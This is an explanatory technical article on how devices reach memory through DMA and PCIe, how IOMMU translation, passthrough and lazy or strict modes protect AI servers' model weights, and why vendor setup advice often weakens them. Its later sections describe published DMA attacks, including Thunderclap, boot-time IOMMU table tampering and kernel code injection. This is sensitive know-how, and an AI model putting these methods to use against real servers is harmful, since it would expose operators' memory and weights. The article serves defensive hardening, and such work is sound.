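# DMA, the IOMMU and GPUDirect RDMA: how devices reach memory without the CPU's access checks

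## How do devices read memory without the CPU?

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card, GPU or solid-state drive read and write the computer's memory directly while the CPU does other work. Almost every fast device uses it, because copying through the CPU would be too slow. A 40 Gb/s network card can move up to 60 million packets per second, and each packet may need several memory accesses. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019), a study of hostile peripherals, puts the resulting load at around 100 million DMA operations per second in each direction. Network cards in AI servers now run at 800 Gb/s.

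DMA is fast, but it creates a security risk because it bypasses the checks that a CPU applies to software. A device with unrestricted DMA can copy passwords, encryption keys or model weights out of memory and overwrite the operating system's code. In the early 2000s, attackers began copying computers' physical memory through FireWire, an external connector that gave plugged-in equipment DMA. They then searched the copy for passwords and disk encryption keys.

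### What the CPU checks

A program on a modern CPU uses virtual addresses, which a part of the CPU called the memory management unit (MMU) translates into physical addresses, the real locations of the data in memory. The MMU looks up each translation in page tables, which the operating system's kernel writes. Each entry covers one page of memory, usually 4 KiB, and records whether the program may read, write or execute it. Every process has its own tables, and the CPU changes tables whenever it switches to another process. If a physical page isn't in a program's tables, the program has no virtual address for it and can't access it.

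The CPU runs ordinary programs at a low privilege level and the kernel at a higher one. Only code at the higher level can change the page tables or access pages reserved for the kernel. On a machine that hosts virtual machines, the hypervisor (the software that runs them) adds another set of tables beneath each virtual machine's own, so even a virtual machine's kernel cannot access another virtual machine's memory.

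All of this happens inside the CPU as it executes an instruction, and a device's read is not a CPU instruction. The Linux kernel's *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, explains what this means for a driver, the kernel code that operates a device. When the driver allocates a buffer, it gets a virtual address that it can use but the device cannot, because DMA does not go through the CPU's virtual memory system. The driver has to give the device a different kind of address, which on simple systems is the buffer's physical address.

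The kernel can refuse a transfer from memory that the program has no right to access, but only before the transfer starts. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) describes the standard sequence. A program passes the driver a pointer and a length, and the kernel translates that range into a list of physical pages and pins them so they stay in place during the transfer. The driver then loads the list into the device's DMA engine, and the transfer starts. Once the engine has the list, the CPU's page tables don't stop the device from reading pages outside it.

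### One read, from request to reply

Devices in a server reach memory over PCI Express (PCIe). Xillybus (2012), which makes PCIe interface designs for programmable chips, describes PCIe as a packet network that imitates an older shared bus. Each card has its own wires to a switch or the CPU, and reads and writes travel along them as packets.

To read from memory, a network card builds a request packet that contains the address, the amount of data to read, a tag and a requester ID. The tag lets the card match replies to requests when several are outstanding. The requester ID identifies the sender, and according to AMD's *Completer Request Descriptor Formats*, its 16 bits normally divide into 8 for the bus, 5 for the device and 3 for the function. For example, NVIDIA's guide to the DGX B300, an eight-GPU AI server, lists one network card at 17:00.0, which means bus 17 (in hexadecimal), device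 0, function 0. That card's requester ID is therefore 1700 in hexadecimal. The card fills in the ID itself, using numbers it received when the system configured it. The basic request has no field for the program, the user or the privilege level behind the read.

Switches route the request by its address. According to the textbook chapter *Address Spaces & Transaction Routing* (2003), a switch compares the address first with its own ranges and then with those of the devices below it. The packet goes to the matching destination, or up towards the CPU to the root complex if there is no match. The root complex, the hardware that joins PCIe to the memory controller, fetches the data and returns it in a completion packet carrying the original requester ID and tag. Switches route this reply by ID instead of by address. A large read may return several completions, as Intel's *Throughput for Reads*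 notes, and a refused read returns an error status.

Writes are simpler. The device sends the address and data together and receives no reply, so it has no confirmation that the write reached memory.

### Bus mastering and BARs

Software has to turn on DMA by setting a bit in the device's configuration registers before an ordinary device will send such requests. Engineers call this bus mastering because a card once had to take control of a shared bus. *How To Write Linux PCI Drivers*, by Mares and Grundler, describes the kernel calls that set and clear the bit. It also warns driver writers to stop all DMA before freeing the memory that controls it, because a device that keeps going can corrupt memory or crash the machine. It says several mature drivers once got this wrong.

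The bit turns DMA on or off for the whole device but does not limit which addresses the device can access. It also sits in the device's own registers, so malicious hardware can ignore it.

Traffic in the other direction depends on base address registers (BARs), which expose some of a device's registers or memory as a range of addresses. At startup, system software finds out how large a range the device needs and writes a starting address into the BAR. In an example from *Address Spaces & Transaction Routing*, a device needs 1 MB and gets a range starting at the 2 GB mark. The device then responds to any read or write within that range. Drivers use these ranges to operate devices. For example, a CPU store to the right address can load a DMA engine's list or start a transfer.

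A BAR range works the same way for another device as it does for the CPU. NVIDIA notes that a PCIe device reads and writes another device's BAR addresses just as it would system memory. So if a GPU exposes its memory through a BAR, a network card with the right address can read that memory without involving the host's memory.

The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) sits between devices and main memory. It translates the addresses in devices' requests and rejects requests for addresses outside the ranges the operating system has allowed. It does for devices roughly what the MMU does for programs, but only if the operating system has turned it on and the request passes through it.

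### Inside an AI server

The DGX B300 has most of the parts that matter here.

| Part | In the DGX B300 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 2 Intel Xeon processors | Run the operating system and connect PCIe to main memory |
| Main memory | 2 TB, expandable to 4 TB | Holds the operating system, programs and file data |
| GPUs | 8, with 288 GB of memory each | Run the model |
| Cluster network cards | 8 ConnectX-8 cards, 800 Gb/s each | Carry traffic between GPUs in different servers |
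| DPUs | 2 BlueField-3 cards | Connect to the storage and management networks |
| Drives | 8 data drives and 2 boot drives | Store files, including copies of weights |
| BMC | 1, with its own network port | Manages the server remotely |

A DPU (data processing unit) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. According to NVIDIA's *Components*, which describes servers of the same generation, those processors control the card's network resources in the BlueField's usual mode, and the host's traffic passes through a virtual switch running on them. A BMC (baseboard management controller) is a small computer that stays on whenever the server has power. The DGX B300's BMC provides a remote keyboard, screen and storage, and it remains available when too few power supplies are working for the server to boot. Many BlueField cards also have their own BMC.

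Each GPU is paired with a ConnectX-8 card on the same board, and the two exchange data directly over PCIe. The ConnectX-8 contains a PCIe switch, which replaces the separate switch chips in many older servers. Eight PCIe links connect the board to the CPUs. The GPUs also exchange data with one another over NVLink, an NVIDIA interconnect that is separate from PCIe. Other designs combine similar parts in different numbers. For example, the GB300 compute tray in NVIDIA's *Appendix B* has two NVIDIA Grace CPUs, four GPUs, four ConnectX-8 cards and one BlueField.

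### Where the weights lie in plaintext

The data drives in the DGX B300 encrypt what they store, which helps protect the data if someone steals a drive. A running, unlocked drive decrypts data before sending it, so weights normally cross PCIe in plaintext. If the operator has encrypted the weight files separately, software has to decrypt them before the GPU can use them. Confidential computing is an exception because it adds hardware encryption to parts of this path.

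The data usually goes to main memory next, where operating systems keep recently read file data in an area called the page cache. *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors* (2025) describes how programs using the existing library for safetensors, a common weight format, cut the weights into slices for each GPU in main memory and then copy the slices to the GPUs. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes Alibaba's serving engine, which reads weight files one after another through a single shared memory buffer, so the buffer holds different parts of the model in turn.

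Model weights can be in main memory well before a GPU needs them. *DeepServe* (2025) describes a system that serves models on accelerators called NPUs. The system predicts which models will soon need more capacity and loads their weights into the page cache ahead of time. This speeds up scaling but leaves a plaintext copy in host memory while the prediction holds, so an attacker who can read main memory may be able to steal the weights without accessing an accelerator.

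GPU memory holds the weights for as long as the model is running, and sometimes longer. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a background process that keeps the weights in GPU memory when the serving software crashes, so a new copy of the software can use them. Killing the serving process on such a system therefore does not clear the weights. Reusing them cut the weight loading time for one very large model from about 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds.

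Some routes skip main memory. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains that GPUDirect Storage uses DMA to move data directly between a drive and GPU memory. That paper is about KV caches, the stored intermediate results of users' sessions, but fastsafetensors uses the same feature for weights. DeepServe can also copy weights from an accelerator that is already running the model, over a direct link or the network. These routes avoid putting a plaintext copy in host memory, but they require devices to reach accelerator memory directly.

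### Four attackers

How dangerous any of this is depends on what the attacker controls at the start.

An attacker can misuse a device that works as designed if they can send it commands. A malicious kernel driver could do this, but on an ordinary machine the kernel can already read all of memory through the CPU, so DMA adds little. Software that controls a device without controlling the host is more worrying. Examples are a virtual machine that has a whole GPU assigned to it and a user's program that exploits a flaw in a driver. Code running on a GPU can also send commands to other devices. Two storage systems, GeminiFS and Tutti, let such code submit commands straight to a drive, which then performs the DMA.

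**A device with compromised firmware.** The attacker controls the code on the device's processor, perhaps after a malicious update or tampering in the factory. This code can send requests that no driver ordered while the device continues to work normally. Markettos and colleagues consider, for example, a server network card that arrives with data-stealing firmware already installed. However, the chip's circuits may not be able to produce every kind of packet an attacker would like.

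An attacker with physical access to the server or a place in its supply chain can **build or swap in hostile hardware**, which lets them design the circuits too. Markettos and colleagues built a working imitation of an Intel network card on a programmable chip. Such a device can report any model number, which lets the attacker choose which driver the operating system loads. Attackers can also buy boards that read memory over PCIe. In *Thunderhammer*, Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues (2025) used one whose supplied design works only on machines with the IOMMU turned off. They then changed its circuitry so that it could send a request about every 17 nanoseconds instead of every 117.

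Remote direct memory access (RDMA) extends DMA across a network. One machine sends a request, and the network card in a second machine fulfils it by reading or writing the second machine's memory. An attacker must control a machine that can reach that card and must have a valid key for the memory. The attacker doesn't need to run malicious code on the second machine, whose CPU takes no part in the individual read.

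An attacker can move from one of these positions to another. For example, a tenant's program can start by sending commands to an uncompromised GPU, then exploit a bug in its firmware to take control of it. Checking every address in the tenant's commands then no longer helps, because the firmware can send its own requests without going through the driver.

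## What does an IOMMU check, and when is it off?

An IOMMU checks which device sent a memory request and whether the operating system has given that device access to the requested address. Intel's VT-d, AMD's AMD-Vi and Arm's SMMU are all IOMMUs and work in much the same way. Setup guides for AI hardware often tell operators to turn the IOMMU off or to use a mode that lets every memory request through.

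### One check, step by step

The check relies on entries that the operating system makes before a transfer. *An Introduction to IOMMU Infrastructure in the Linux Kernel* (Huang, 2021) describes the process in Linux. A driver asks the kernel to map a buffer for DMA. The kernel chooses an IOVA, the address the device will use, and writes an entry that links this address to the buffer's physical page. The driver then passes the IOVA to the device. After the transfer, the driver asks the kernel to unmap the buffer, and the kernel removes the entry.

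When the device sends a request, the IOMMU handles it like this:

1. It uses the requester ID to find the device's entry in a table in main memory. AMD's device table has one entry for each ID. Intel uses two tables: the bus number selects an entry in the first, which points to a second table for that bus.
2. It reads the device's entry. This normally points to a set of page tables, which several devices may share. The entry can instead select passthrough mode, in which case the IOMMU uses the address as a physical address and skips the remaining steps.
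3. It looks for the translation in the IOTLB, its cache of recent translations.
4. If the translation isn't there, it walks the page tables. Each part of the IOVA selects an entry in one table, which points to the next table, until the last entry gives the physical page.
5. It checks whether the entries allow the kind of access requested. Reading and writing have separate permission bits.
6. It sends the request on with the physical address, or refuses it and records a fault.

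For example, the DGX B300 network card at 17:00.0 has requester ID 1700 (the ID and all the addresses here are in hexadecimal). Suppose its driver uses a 4 KiB page at physical address 24F3A6000 to receive packets. The kernel maps the page at IOVA FFFFE000. The card only needs to store incoming data there, so the kernel allows writes but not reads.

The card now writes a packet to FFFFE200. The last three digits, 200, give the position within the page, and the IOMMU leaves them unchanged. With four levels of page tables, the rest of the address selects entries 0, 3, 511 and 510 (in decimal), one at each level. The last entry contains the physical page number, 24F3A6, and allows writes, so the data goes to 24F3A6200.

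Next, the card tries to write to FFFFF200, one page higher. The IOMMU follows the same path through the first three tables, but in the last one it reaches entry 511, which is empty, so it blocks the write.

The card couldn't read from FFFFE200 either, because the entry only allows writes. If the card learned the buffer's physical address, 24F3A6200, and used that instead, the IOMMU would treat it as another IOVA and find no entry for it. A device behind a translating IOMMU therefore can't address a page that the kernel hasn't mapped for it.

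The operating system can see refused reads and writes in the fault log. *Error DMAR*, an old thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, shows such a log from an Intel machine with three GPUs. The log gives the type of access, the device (18:00.0) and the address. There were so many faults that the kernel left out 20,595 messages. The usual fix is to turn off the IOMMU, which stops the messages by removing the check that produces them. The user had found this fix but needed to keep the IOMMU on. Faults like these can come from an ordinary configuration problem, so they don't prove that a device is hostile.

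An IOMMU can also confine a device that a virtual machine controls. The virtual machine's physical addresses differ from the real ones, so the hypervisor sets up page tables that translate these guest addresses into real addresses within that virtual machine's memory. The guest's driver can then program the device directly but cannot make it access another virtual machine's memory. Huang also describes a two-level arrangement in which the guest's own page tables translate the device's addresses first and the hypervisor's tables translate the result.

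The check has some limits even when everything is working:

- The IOMMU grants access to whole pages. If a buffer fills only half of a page, the device can reach whatever is in the other half.
- The IOMMU identifies devices by requester ID. Devices behind a bridge to the older PCI bus can all appear under the bridge's ID, in which case they share its permissions.
- The system firmware can list memory ranges that certain devices must always be able to reach. Linux maps these ranges when it starts the IOMMU, without waiting for a driver to ask.

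### Interrupt remapping

Devices also send interrupts, which make a CPU core stop what it is doing and run specific kernel code. A PCIe device usually sends one by writing a short message to a special address. The message determines which core to interrupt and which code to run, so a hostile device could try to forge an interrupt that should only come from another source. In 2011, researchers attacked the Xen hypervisor this way while its IOMMU was on. They made a network card send an interrupt that Xen handled as a call from a virtual machine.

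Interrupt remapping closes this route. The device's message contains only an index into a table that the operating system controls. The IOMMU looks up the real destination there and checks that the requester ID may use the entry. According to the Linux kernel's *kernel parameters*, remapping is on by default on x86 machines. The boot option `intremap=off` disables it, and `intremap=nosid` disables only the ID check.

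Large servers may need interrupt remapping even if their operators aren't worried about hostile devices. The Linux kernel configuration notes recommend it for machines whose core IDs don't fit in 8 bits. This gives operators a reason to keep the IOMMU running while turning off its memory checks.

### What a hostile device can reach in each mode

| IOMMU mode | Memory within reach | When a driver releases a buffer | Forged interrupts |
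|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Essentially all host memory, and other devices' BARs | Nothing changes | Nothing blocks them |
| Passthrough | Essentially all host memory, and other devices' BARs | Nothing changes | Remapping can block them |
| Translating, lazy | Pages mapped for the device, plus some recently released ones | The device may keep access for a while | Remapping can block them |
| Translating, strict | Pages mapped for the device | The device loses access at once | Remapping can block them |

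The two translating rows apply only to requests that reach the IOMMU, and a PCIe switch can send traffic directly between two devices without going through the IOMMU.

Passthrough mode protects memory about as weakly as having no IOMMU. Huang notes that devices use physical addresses in both cases, but that a host in passthrough mode, unlike one without an IOMMU, can still assign a device to a virtual machine. Linux then moves that device to its own set of page tables, and the IOMMU translates its requests. So a GPU assigned to a tenant may be properly confined while the host's own network cards and drives can reach all physical memory.

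"Passthrough" has two meanings that are easy to confuse, so an administrator who reads that a server uses it needs to find out which one is meant. "PCI passthrough" gives a virtual machine direct control of a device, which is safe only with translation. "IOMMU passthrough" means skipping translation for the devices that the host keeps.

Lazy and strict modes differ in when the kernel clears old translations from the IOTLB. In the example above, the kernel removes the entry for FFFFE000 once it has finished with the packet. The IOTLB may still hold the old translation, and the kernel may soon reuse the physical page to hold something else, such as an encryption key. In strict mode, the kernel clears the cached translation before it finishes releasing the buffer. In lazy mode, it clears many old translations together later, and until then a hostile device could read or change the page's new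 contents. Lazy mode is faster because it clears the cache less often. Each clearing took about 2,000 CPU cycles on one older generation of Intel processors, and a fast network card may use a new buffer for every packet.

Strict mode still depends on the driver to unmap the buffer. If a buggy driver frees a page without unmapping it, the device can still access that page. The Linux kernel has a debugging check for this mistake, but it is off by default because it slows the system down.

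Linux always uses strict mode for devices it considers untrusted, and copies their data through bounce buffers so that they can't read unrelated data in the same page. However, it mainly applies this label to devices on external ports such as Thunderbolt. It normally trusts a network card or GPU inside a server, so the operator's choice of mode determines what that device can reach.

### Linux defaults and boot options

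The standard Linux kernel translates addresses by default, using lazy mode on Intel and AMD machines and strict mode on Arm. The person building the kernel can choose another default, and an administrator can override it with boot options.

| Setting | Intel | AMD | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard default | On, lazy | On, lazy | On, strict |
| IOMMU off | `intel_iommu=off` | `amd_iommu=off` | – |
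| Passthrough | `iommu.passthrough=1` or `iommu=pt` | `iommu.passthrough=1` or `iommu=pt` | `iommu.passthrough=1` |
| Translation | `iommu.passthrough=0` or `iommu=nopt` | `iommu.passthrough=0` or `iommu=nopt` | `iommu.passthrough=0` |
| Lazy invalidation | `iommu.strict=0` | `iommu.strict=0` | `iommu.strict=0` |
| Strict invalidation | `iommu.strict=1` | `iommu.strict=1` | `iommu.strict=1` |

The difference between x86 and Arm is partly historical. In *iommu*, a 2021 kernel patch, Murphy limited the lazy default to a few architectures, including x86. He argued that it wasn't worth quietly weakening isolation for users elsewhere who expected the stronger setting.

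Many servers don't run the standard kernel, though. According to Huang's 2021 list, Red Hat Enterprise Linux switched its default from translation to passthrough in version 8. SUSE Linux Enterprise Server made the same change in version 12 SP5 and again in version 15 SP1. Huang says this let a host assign devices to virtual machines without the administrator changing the IOMMU mode. These defaults may have changed since, so an operator should check the default in the installed version.

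An administrator can't tell which mode a machine is in from a boot command with no IOMMU options. If `iommu.passthrough` or `iommu.strict` is missing, the kernel uses the default its builder chose for that option. Intel's IOMMU driver also has its own setting, which the Linux kernel turns on by default. If a distribution has changed that default, the administrator has to add `intel_iommu=on`.

Some options also provide less protection than they seem to. AMD's `force_isolation` doesn't override `iommu=pt`, so it doesn't guarantee translation. On x86, `iommu=soft` selects bounce buffers managed by software, which can stop the system from using a hardware IOMMU, according to the Linux kernel documentation. Software bounce buffers alone don't prevent a hostile device from sending requests for other addresses.

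Tboot, a program that uses Intel hardware to verify the software a machine boots, forces the Intel IOMMU on. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this could slow down devices such as 40 Gb/s network cards, even if the IOMMU isn't changing any addresses. The `tboot_noforce` option stops tboot from forcing the IOMMU on but, according to the same documentation, makes the system vulnerable to DMA attacks.

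### What GPU vendors tell operators

Much of the advice to weaken the IOMMU comes from a problem with traffic between devices. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs, works best when a GPU and a network card can exchange data directly. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* explains that I/O virtualization (its term here for VT-d or the IOMMU) can send this traffic to the CPU's root complex instead, which can make transfers much slower or cause them to hang.

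For servers without virtual machines, NVIDIA recommends disabling ACS, the switch settings that send such traffic upwards. It says virtual machines need ACS. On some systems, an operator can disable ACS by turning off VT-d in the BIOS. This is drastic, because Linux can't use an IOMMU that the BIOS hides, so drives, management chips and every other device lose their checks along with the GPUs and network cards. Adding `intel_iommu=on` at boot doesn't help, because the firmware no longer reports the hardware to Linux.

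An IOMMU can also break GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card access GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's May 2026 guide says all physical addresses must be the same for both devices. In the basic method, the network card's driver gets the physical addresses of the GPU's BAR pages and gives them to the card. If an IOMMU then treats those addresses as IOVAs, it will reject the request or send it to the wrong place. Passthrough mode avoids this because it leaves the addresses unchanged. A user on NVIDIA's forum, in *How do vGPU support GPUDirect RDMA/storage under SR-IOV?*, summarises the CUDA documentation as requiring the IOMMU to be disabled or in passthrough mode.

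Drivers can avoid that requirement on some servers. Since CUDA 8.0, a version of NVIDIA's GPU programming platform, NVIDIA has provided functions that map the GPU's BAR pages into another device's address space. These functions are mainly meant for platforms where the addresses a network card must use differ from the physical ones. Whether a particular server can use GPUDirect RDMA with translation on therefore depends on its drivers and PCIe layout. NVIDIA's advice also varies by platform. For Grace Blackwell systems, NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* tells operators to use specific ACS settings and to remove an older package that turned ACS off.

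AMD is more explicit about which mode to use. AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)*, part of the documentation for its ROCm GPU software, gives this advice:

- **Instinct accelerators**, AMD's data-centre GPUs, should use passthrough.
- **Radeon GPUs** should use translation if they need to exchange data directly over PCIe, and passthrough if they don't.
- Operators should only disable the IOMMU on older Linux systems whose kernels can't otherwise support direct transfers.

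AMD's main reason for passthrough is compatibility. All devices share one set of addresses, which works with other vendors' drivers, and interrupt remapping stays on for CPUs with many cores. Instinct GPUs exchange data with one another over a separate AMD link instead of PCIe, but network cards still reach them over PCIe.

With translation on, Linux can give each device addresses within the range it can use. That is the reason for the Radeon recommendation, which isn't about security either. AMD lists blocking unauthorised DMA among the IOMMU's purposes, but the mode it recommends for its data-centre GPUs doesn't block it for devices that the host controls.

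Server makers have given similar advice. When a customer reported errors and poor results in an NVIDIA GPU-to-GPU test on an H12SSW-AN6 motherboard, Supermicro (2021) advised disabling the IOMMU in the BIOS before running the test on Linux, but enabling it on Windows Server 2019. The answer doesn't mention turning it back on under Linux afterwards.

This advice is reasonable for an operator who cares only about speed and trusts every device in the machine. On a server that holds valuable model weights, however, following it lets one compromised network card read all of host memory. It also conflicts with the usual security advice to enable the IOMMU. The conflict is easy to miss because an IOMMU in passthrough mode is still enabled, and Linux detects it, starts it and uses it for interrupts. An operator could follow AMD's guide, truthfully tell an auditor that the IOMMU is on, and have no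 memory protection against the host's own devices. Security requirements should therefore specify translation and whether it must be strict.

### Before the operating system takes over

Even a server with strict translation may start with its IOMMU off. Firmware runs first, finds the PCIe devices and assigns their bus numbers. A device may already be able to send DMA requests at that point, because firmware has often turned on bus mastering early for compatibility. The operating system loads later, and its IOMMU driver builds the translation tables in main memory, writes their location to a register and sets a bit that turns on translation. Until then, a hostile device may be able to read and write memory freely unless the firmware has provided some other protection.

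The IOMMU's own tables are part of that memory. Researchers exploited this on a Dell Precision T1700 workstation running Linux 4.3.4, using a PCIe device built on a programmable chip. The device waited for Linux to write the tables, then changed the entry for its own bus to passthrough mode. Linux then turned on the IOMMU with the altered tables. The IOMMU restricted other devices as usual, but the hostile device could reach all of memory. The researchers used this access to change kernel code so that an ordinary program could get administrator rights.

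The device had very little time to make the change, but it didn't have to search for the tables because Linux put them at the same physical address on every boot as long as the hardware, firmware and kernel stayed the same. An attacker who could examine one machine could therefore learn where the tables would be on an identical one. This was a problem for companies that bought identical office computers, and it could also matter in an AI cluster with hundreds of identical servers. The demonstration used a desktop-class machine and a 2016 kernel, so it doesn't establish that the attack works on current servers.

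Firmware can close much of the gap by keeping bus mastering off until a device needs it. Intel hardware can also block DMA to chosen ranges of memory before translation starts, and an operating system could put its IOMMU tables in those ranges. Alternatively, the firmware can turn on the IOMMU and keep it on until the operating system takes over. Many newer computers offer this as "pre-boot DMA protection".

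The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (December 2025) disclosed that firmware on some ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI motherboards reported DMA protection as active without having started the IOMMU properly. An attacker who plugged in a malicious PCIe device could read memory or inject code before the operating system loaded. Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot Games found the problem, which has a separate CVE number for each manufacturer.

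The false report that protection was on makes this worse than an ordinary missing feature, because it would have misled any administrator who checked the firmware's status and any software that relied on it. The manufacturers began releasing firmware updates to fix the problem. ASUS also told customers to change a BIOS setting to "Enable with Full Protection", so the update alone may not be enough on its boards.

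No server boards are publicly known to be affected, but the information is incomplete. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) says the affected ASUS boards use Intel desktop and workstation chipsets. The ASUS list includes the W790 workstation chipset, and Gigabyte's list includes AMD's TRX50 workstation platform. Both are for machines that can hold several GPUs, so a small AI lab could well be using one.

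Among server makers, Supermicro told the CERT Coordination Center that two of the four CVEs did not affect its BIOS, and the notice lists its status for the other two as unknown. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo had not provided a statement when the notice was last revised on 22 December 2025, so their status was also unknown. NVIDIA isn't among the 24 vendors listed. The notice lists Intel, AMD and three major firmware suppliers as not affected, and one of those suppliers, AMI, said the problem was outside its code. This suggests that the motherboard makers introduced the mistakes in their own changes. If so, sharing a firmware supplier with an affected motherboard maker wouldn't show whether a server maker's products are affected.

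The CERT notice concerns an attacker with physical access, but a network card with compromised firmware is already inside the server. It could work normally for months and then access host memory during a reboot, before the IOMMU starts. If the server runs in passthrough mode, the card can read host memory at any time, so fixing the boot-time gap is most useful on servers that use translation after boot.

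## What can a hostile device still do when the IOMMU is on?

A translating IOMMU keeps a device out of pages that the kernel hasn't mapped for it, but a working network card always has some pages mapped. A hostile card can look for other data in those pages, keep using them after the kernel has released them, or fill them with data that misleads its driver. Researchers have used these weaknesses to read private network traffic and run their own code in the kernel with the IOMMU on.

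### Other data in the same page

A standard Ethernet packet carries up to 1,500 bytes, but an IOMMU page is usually 4,096 bytes. If a driver maps a 1,500-byte packet buffer, the device can also reach the other 2,596 bytes of the page.

Linux uses the same general allocator for many device buffers and for its own records, and this allocator puts items of similar size in the same page, so a page that a device can reach may also hold kernel records. *Characterizing, Exploiting, and Detecting DMA Code Injection Vulnerabilities* (Markuze, Vargaftik and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that reports such overlaps on a running machine. While the machine downloaded and compiled a large software project with light network traffic, the tool found many pages that devices could reach and that also held the kernel's network or file system records.

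Separate read and write permissions limit the damage. A card that only stores incoming packets in a page can overwrite the neighbouring data but can't read it, and the reverse is true for outgoing packets. But if two buffers in the same page need different permissions, the device gets both. It also keeps access to the whole page after the kernel releases one of the buffers, because the other's mapping is still valid.

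### After the kernel releases a buffer

In lazy mode, a released buffer's old translation stays in the IOTLB for a while, so a hostile device can still access the buffer. According to *True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks* (Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir, 2016), Linux cleared old translations once it had collected 250 of them or 10 milliseconds had passed, whichever came first. A busy network card can release 250 buffers in far less than 10 milliseconds, so the period of access is longest when traffic is light. All CPU cores shared one list of translations to clear, which slowed them down. Giving each core its own list is faster but lengthens the period of access.

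During this time, a hostile card could change a packet that the firewall has already approved. The kernel may also soon put new data in the page, because Linux prefers to reuse pages that are still in the CPU's cache.

The 2016 paper doesn't include a working attack, but a bug in the researchers' code overwrote a buffer within 10 microseconds of its release and crashed Linux, which suggests the window is long enough to matter.

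### Data that the driver trusts

A driver and its device also need memory that both can use at the same time. Network cards use rings, which are circular lists of buffers. The driver adds buffers to the list, and the card reports when it has finished with them. Linux normally gives a ring whole pages of its own, so the device finds no unrelated data there.

A hostile device can still do harm by changing the contents of shared memory, which it can do at any time. For example, a driver might check that a length is valid and then read it again when copying the data. A hostile device can change the length between the two reads. The IOMMU allows this because the device has permission to write to that page.

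Gal Beniamini showed in 2017 that such an attack is practical. According to Markettos and colleagues, he took over a phone's Broadcom Wi-Fi chip by radio. On Apple's iOS, he then changed the IOMMU's mappings by exploiting the code that handled a ring. The chip wrote only to memory it was allowed to use at the time. GPU drivers face a similar problem with data that a GPU writes.

Markettos and colleagues think this kind of flaw is common because programmers wrote thousands of drivers on the assumption that the hardware could be trusted. By contrast, kernel developers have spent decades defending against attacks through system calls, the kernel functions that ordinary programs use.

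### Thunderclap

Earlier papers had suggested that page sharing and late invalidation could weaken an IOMMU but hadn't described working attacks. Most earlier attack boards requested the addresses they wanted, and a translating IOMMU blocks those requests.

Thunderclap's imitation Intel network card was more convincing. A processor on its programmable chip ran a software model of the real card, so the operating system loaded the usual driver, exchanged packets with the card and gave it buffers. By contrast, a board that reported the right model number but didn't behave like a network card got no access to memory on FreeBSD.

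The researchers tested nine machines. Most were laptops and desktops, and one had a Xeon server board. Most of the operating systems left the IOMMU off at the time, so the researchers turned it on where they could.

| System | How it used the IOMMU | What the card obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, and 10 Home and Pro | Not at all | Read and write access to all memory |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | As part of an optional feature, with one set of page tables for all devices | Almost all memory outside a small protected area |
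| macOS | On by default, with one set of page tables for all devices | Decrypted VPN traffic from another network card, and administrator control |
| FreeBSD (TrueOS 10.3) | Off by default, with separate page tables for each device | The ability to make the kernel run code of the attacker's choice |
| Linux | Off by default in the versions tested, with separate page tables for each device | Decrypted VPN traffic, messages between local programs, and kernel data |

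The macOS attack relied on page sharing. Some of the kernel's records about network packets included the address of a function to call when freeing the packet's memory. These records were in pages that the card could write to, so the card replaced the address and the kernel ran a function the researchers had chosen. macOS loads its kernel at a random location to make such attacks harder, but other drivers had left kernel addresses in pages that every device could read. *Struck by a Thunderbolt* (2019), a post about the research on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that a network card on macOS could read the display and the keystrokes from a USB keyboard.

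On Linux, the card did not report that it had sent its packets. Linux kept the packets' pages mapped while it waited for that report, and the card read other parts of those pages as the kernel reused them. Strict invalidation doesn't help here, because the kernel hasn't released the buffer yet.

The researchers also examined the pages that Linux gave to a genuine Intel network card. One contained a table of functions for rewriting packets' addresses. A hostile card could have changed the table to redirect traffic to an attacker, although the researchers didn't demonstrate this. They also found that a device could bypass the IOMMU completely on Linux by using ATS.

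The companies mostly responded with narrow fixes:

- Apple changed macOS 10.12.4 to mask the function addresses with a secret value and move some related settings out of devices' reach. Markuze, Vargaftik and colleagues later noted that one of the masked addresses has only two possible values, so an attacker who learns where the kernel is can work out the secret.
- Microsoft introduced Kernel DMA Protection on computers sold with Windows 10 version 1803. At first it covered Thunderbolt devices but not internal PCIe cards.
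- Intel changed Linux 5.0 to turn on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt ports and turn off ATS for them.
- The FreeBSD Project said its security team didn't treat malicious devices as part of its threat model. As far as Markuze, Vargaftik and colleagues knew, the flaw was still there in October 2020.

These fixes make sense for a laptop whose owner might plug in a stranger's charger. They protect a server much less, because the likely threat there is compromised firmware on a card that is already installed.

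### Running code in the Linux kernel

Thunderclap's macOS attack didn't work on Linux because Linux keeps the equivalent function addresses on different pages from the packet data. Markuze, Vargaftik and colleagues found a way around this separation. Linux puts a second record inside each packet's data buffer, and that record can lead the kernel to a function it calls when freeing the packet.

To exploit this, a network card needs write access to the record after the kernel has set it up but before the kernel uses it. The card also needs the kernel's own address for a buffer that the card has filled. This is harder to get, because the driver gives the card only the IOVA.

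One solution relies on a server starting up in much the same way each time. The researchers rebooted a server 256 times and recorded which physical pages the driver for its ConnectX network card received. The driver received many of the same pages in more than half of the reboots on Linux 5.0, and in more than 95% on Linux 4.15. An attacker with an identical server could therefore make a good guess at which pages the driver would receive. The method works better on servers with many CPU cores, because the driver uses more memory on them.

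The researchers used this method to run code in the kernel of a 28-core Dell server with Linux 5.0 and an Intel IOMMU. To simulate a compromised network card, they set up a FireWire controller to share the real card's page tables, then sent the malicious requests through it from a second computer. This shows what a hostile card could do with its normal access, but not how hard it would be to take over the card's firmware.

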